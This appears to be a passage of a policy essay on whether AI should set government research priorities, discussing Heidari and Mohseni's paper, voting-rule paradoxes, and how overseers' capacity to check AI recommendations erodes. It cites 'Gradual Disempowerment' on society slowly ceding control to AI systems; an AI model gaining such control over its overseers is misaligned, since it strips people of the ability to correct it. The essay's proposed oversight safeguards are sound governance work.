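A funder that wants to save the most lives now will choose heart disease. One that wants to save the most years of life will choose childhood cancer if it discounts future benefits by more than about 3.9% a year, and antibiotics if it gives later generations more weight by discounting less. At 3.9%, 600,000 years of life in 60 years' time count for as much as 60,000 now. A national funder also has to decide how much lives in other countries count. More data would not settle these choices, because the forecasts are already perfect.

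### Would it help if the AI knew our values?

A supporter of delegation might reply that the AI could learn how people weigh children against the old, or the present against the future, and choose on their behalf.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) addresses the strongest form of this argument. Hoda Heidari works on machine learning and Aydin Mohseni on philosophy, both at Carnegie Mellon University. Their October paper assumes that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so its conclusions don't depend on today's models making mistakes. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI might understand human values perfectly.

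They argue that one indispensable aim of science is to give people a lasting, shared understanding of the world that serves human ends. From this they derive two conditions for delegating a scientific task to AI. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions should decide the goals and uses of research, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

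Heidari and Mohseni respond to the case of a perfect AI by comparing it to elections. Even if a computer could predict an election result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They think the same is true of research priorities. They draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that the people affected settle what is significant by deliberating about it. On this view, people form their values partly through the discussion, so an AI that skipped it would leave out the step that gives the decision its authority.

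There is a further difficulty, which doesn't depend on Kitcher's theory. Suppose the AI knows exactly how everyone ranks the three programmes:

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Childhood cancer | Antibiotics | Heart disease |
| 35% | Heart disease | Antibiotics | Childhood cancer |
| 25% | Antibiotics | Heart disease | Childhood cancer |

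Childhood cancer has the most first choices. Heart disease wins a run-off between the two leading programmes, beating childhood cancer by 60% to 40%. Antibiotics wins if each programme is compared with each of the others, with 65% against heart disease and 60% against childhood cancer. All three rules look fair, but each produces a different winner. An AI could try to find out which rule people prefer, but they may disagree about that too, so somebody has to make the political choice of which rule to use.

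Heidari and Mohseni accept that human direction has drawbacks, because people can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. In emergencies where the stakes are exceptional, they would let the public or its representatives put speed ahead of understanding and have AI do the research alone, provided they disclose this and prioritize understanding the results later. People must still decide what the research is for. Under this rule, the government's case for speed could justify automating much of the work on a national challenge, but not the choice of challenges.

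### The weak point in the argument

Unlike elections, discussions of research priorities among the people affected seldom take place. Heidari and Mohseni admit that current practice falls short of their ideal. The ESRC's panels consist mostly of academics, and they choose among projects, not fields. If authority comes only from deliberation among the people affected, most present priorities have little of it. Replacing such a panel with an AI that knew what the public wanted would therefore displace little or no public debate.

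Heidari and Mohseni answer that the lack of deliberation is a reason to include more people, not to replace them. That is a good answer if somebody includes them. If nobody does, the choice is between officials who consult few people and an AI system that takes account of many, and the paper gives less reason to prefer the officials.

Officials have the advantage that voters and their representatives can hold them responsible. The day after his report came out, Kratsios had to answer a congressional committee's questions about research cuts. This accountability is limited. According to *OSTP vision for science is a golden age for corporations*, a hostile commentary in Tech Policy Press, he disclaimed knowledge of or responsibility for much of what the agencies had done. But Congress can still change the budget, and voters can change the government. An official who adopts an AI's ranking and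 signs it remains accountable in the same limited way.

The larger danger may be that officials use an AI's seemingly accurate predictions of what people want as an excuse not to ask them. The current lack of consultation is at least visible, so critics can complain about it.

Asking people need not cost much. Paying 100 randomly chosen citizens $300 a day to discuss the list of challenges for four days would cost $120,000. If travel, staff and expert witnesses brought the total to $500,000, that would be 0.01% of the $5 billion pledged for AI in research. The organisers could have an AI predict the group's final ranking before the discussion and keep the prediction sealed until the end. If people changed their minds after hearing one another, a survey of their original opinions would have been a poor substitute for the discussion. If the AI still predicted their final ranking correctly,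 Heidari and Mohseni would want the discussion anyway, but agencies could reasonably rely on such predictions for minor choices.

Future generations are a harder case because they can't attend, so in any system somebody has to speak for them. An AI might do this well by working out how each programme would affect people in 60 years, as long as the people attending can question its assumptions and make the decision themselves.

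### Authority without the means to use it

A government could formally follow Heidari and Mohseni's rule and still lose control of its research priorities if officials kept the power to reject the AI's advice but gradually lost the knowledge or time to do so.

A budget office might have 20 analysts who each work 200 days a year. If an AI system makes 400 funding recommendations a year and an analyst needs five days to check each one properly, checking them all takes half the office's time. The recommendations are usually good, so the agency cuts the team to five analysts. The AI then produces 800 recommendations a year, because producing more takes little extra work. The office can now check only one in four, although the law hasn't changed and the director still signs every decision.

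Knowledge can disappear in a similar way. Jeannot warns that if AI does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities may train fewer students, and in time there will be too few experts to correct the AI. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, and hadn't saved much time. They also cite Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) to warn that a society that no longer understands its systems could slowly cede control to them.

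Direct evidence shows that people defer to automated advice, though little of it concerns research priorities. Heidari and Mohseni cite a 2023 study of radiologists reading mammograms as evidence that seeing an AI's answer first anchors a person's own judgement. In funding decisions, the "la Caixa" Foundation's readers often overruled the software, whereas DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers without reading the applications. The outcomes probably differed in part because one doubtful reader could overturn a flag at the foundation, where the readers' only task was to look for mistakes.

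Deference to AI may be harder to notice when it concerns priorities rather than facts. A radiologist who wrongly follows the software may eventually learn whether the patient had cancer, but no test result will ever prove to an official that they accepted a poor balance between research on childhood cancer and research on heart disease.

The way the paper was written shows how blurred the line can be. Heidari writes that the thesis, outline and first draft were human work, but that the wording of the two-part test began as suggestions from the AI model Claude, and that Claude drafted the comparison with elections from points Heidari supplied. Both authors say they reviewed and edited what they used. Readers have to take their word for who was directing whom, as they would with a minister who signed an AI-drafted research strategy.

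### Keeping the power to disagree

Heidari and Mohseni propose several safeguards. People should set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, adopt a proposal only for reasons they can state, and keep real authority to reject it. They should also make any overrides openly, so that others can object. A named person should answer for each choice. Heidari and Mohseni also recommend publicly governed or open models, because a few companies supply most of the AI that scientists use.

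*Charting a Course for AI in Science* calls for "speed bumps", meaning time for scientists, funders and others to discuss what AI should do before they adopt it, and proposes that scientists lead these discussions. Scientists' leadership makes sense for research methods, but Heidari and Mohseni's account would give the wider public more authority over what research is for.

Requiring officials to state their reasons is a weak safeguard on its own, because an LLM can supply a plausible reason for almost any choice. Having officials record their own ranking before they see the AI's is a stronger safeguard. Heidari and Mohseni treat this order as good practice rather than a rule, because nobody can observe what researchers do in private. An agency, however, can easily enforce it by locking the AI's ranking until officials submit their own.

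The agency also needs to test whether its officials can still catch mistakes. It could slip 20 recommendations with serious errors into a year's work and remove them before any money moved. If the officials caught none, the agency could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than 14% of such errors. It should then hire more analysts or ask the AI for fewer recommendations. The share of recommendations that officials accept isn't a good measure of whether they catch mistakes, because they may accept nearly all of them for good reasons.

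The agency could make some decisions each year without AI, perhaps for one programme in ten, so that officials keep the necessary skills. Under the White House plan, Kratsios wants agencies to set up units that run controlled experiments on their own funding methods, and these units could test the safeguards. A unit could randomly decide which officials see the AI's ranking before making their own and which see it only afterwards, then compare how far each group's final choices differ from the AI's.
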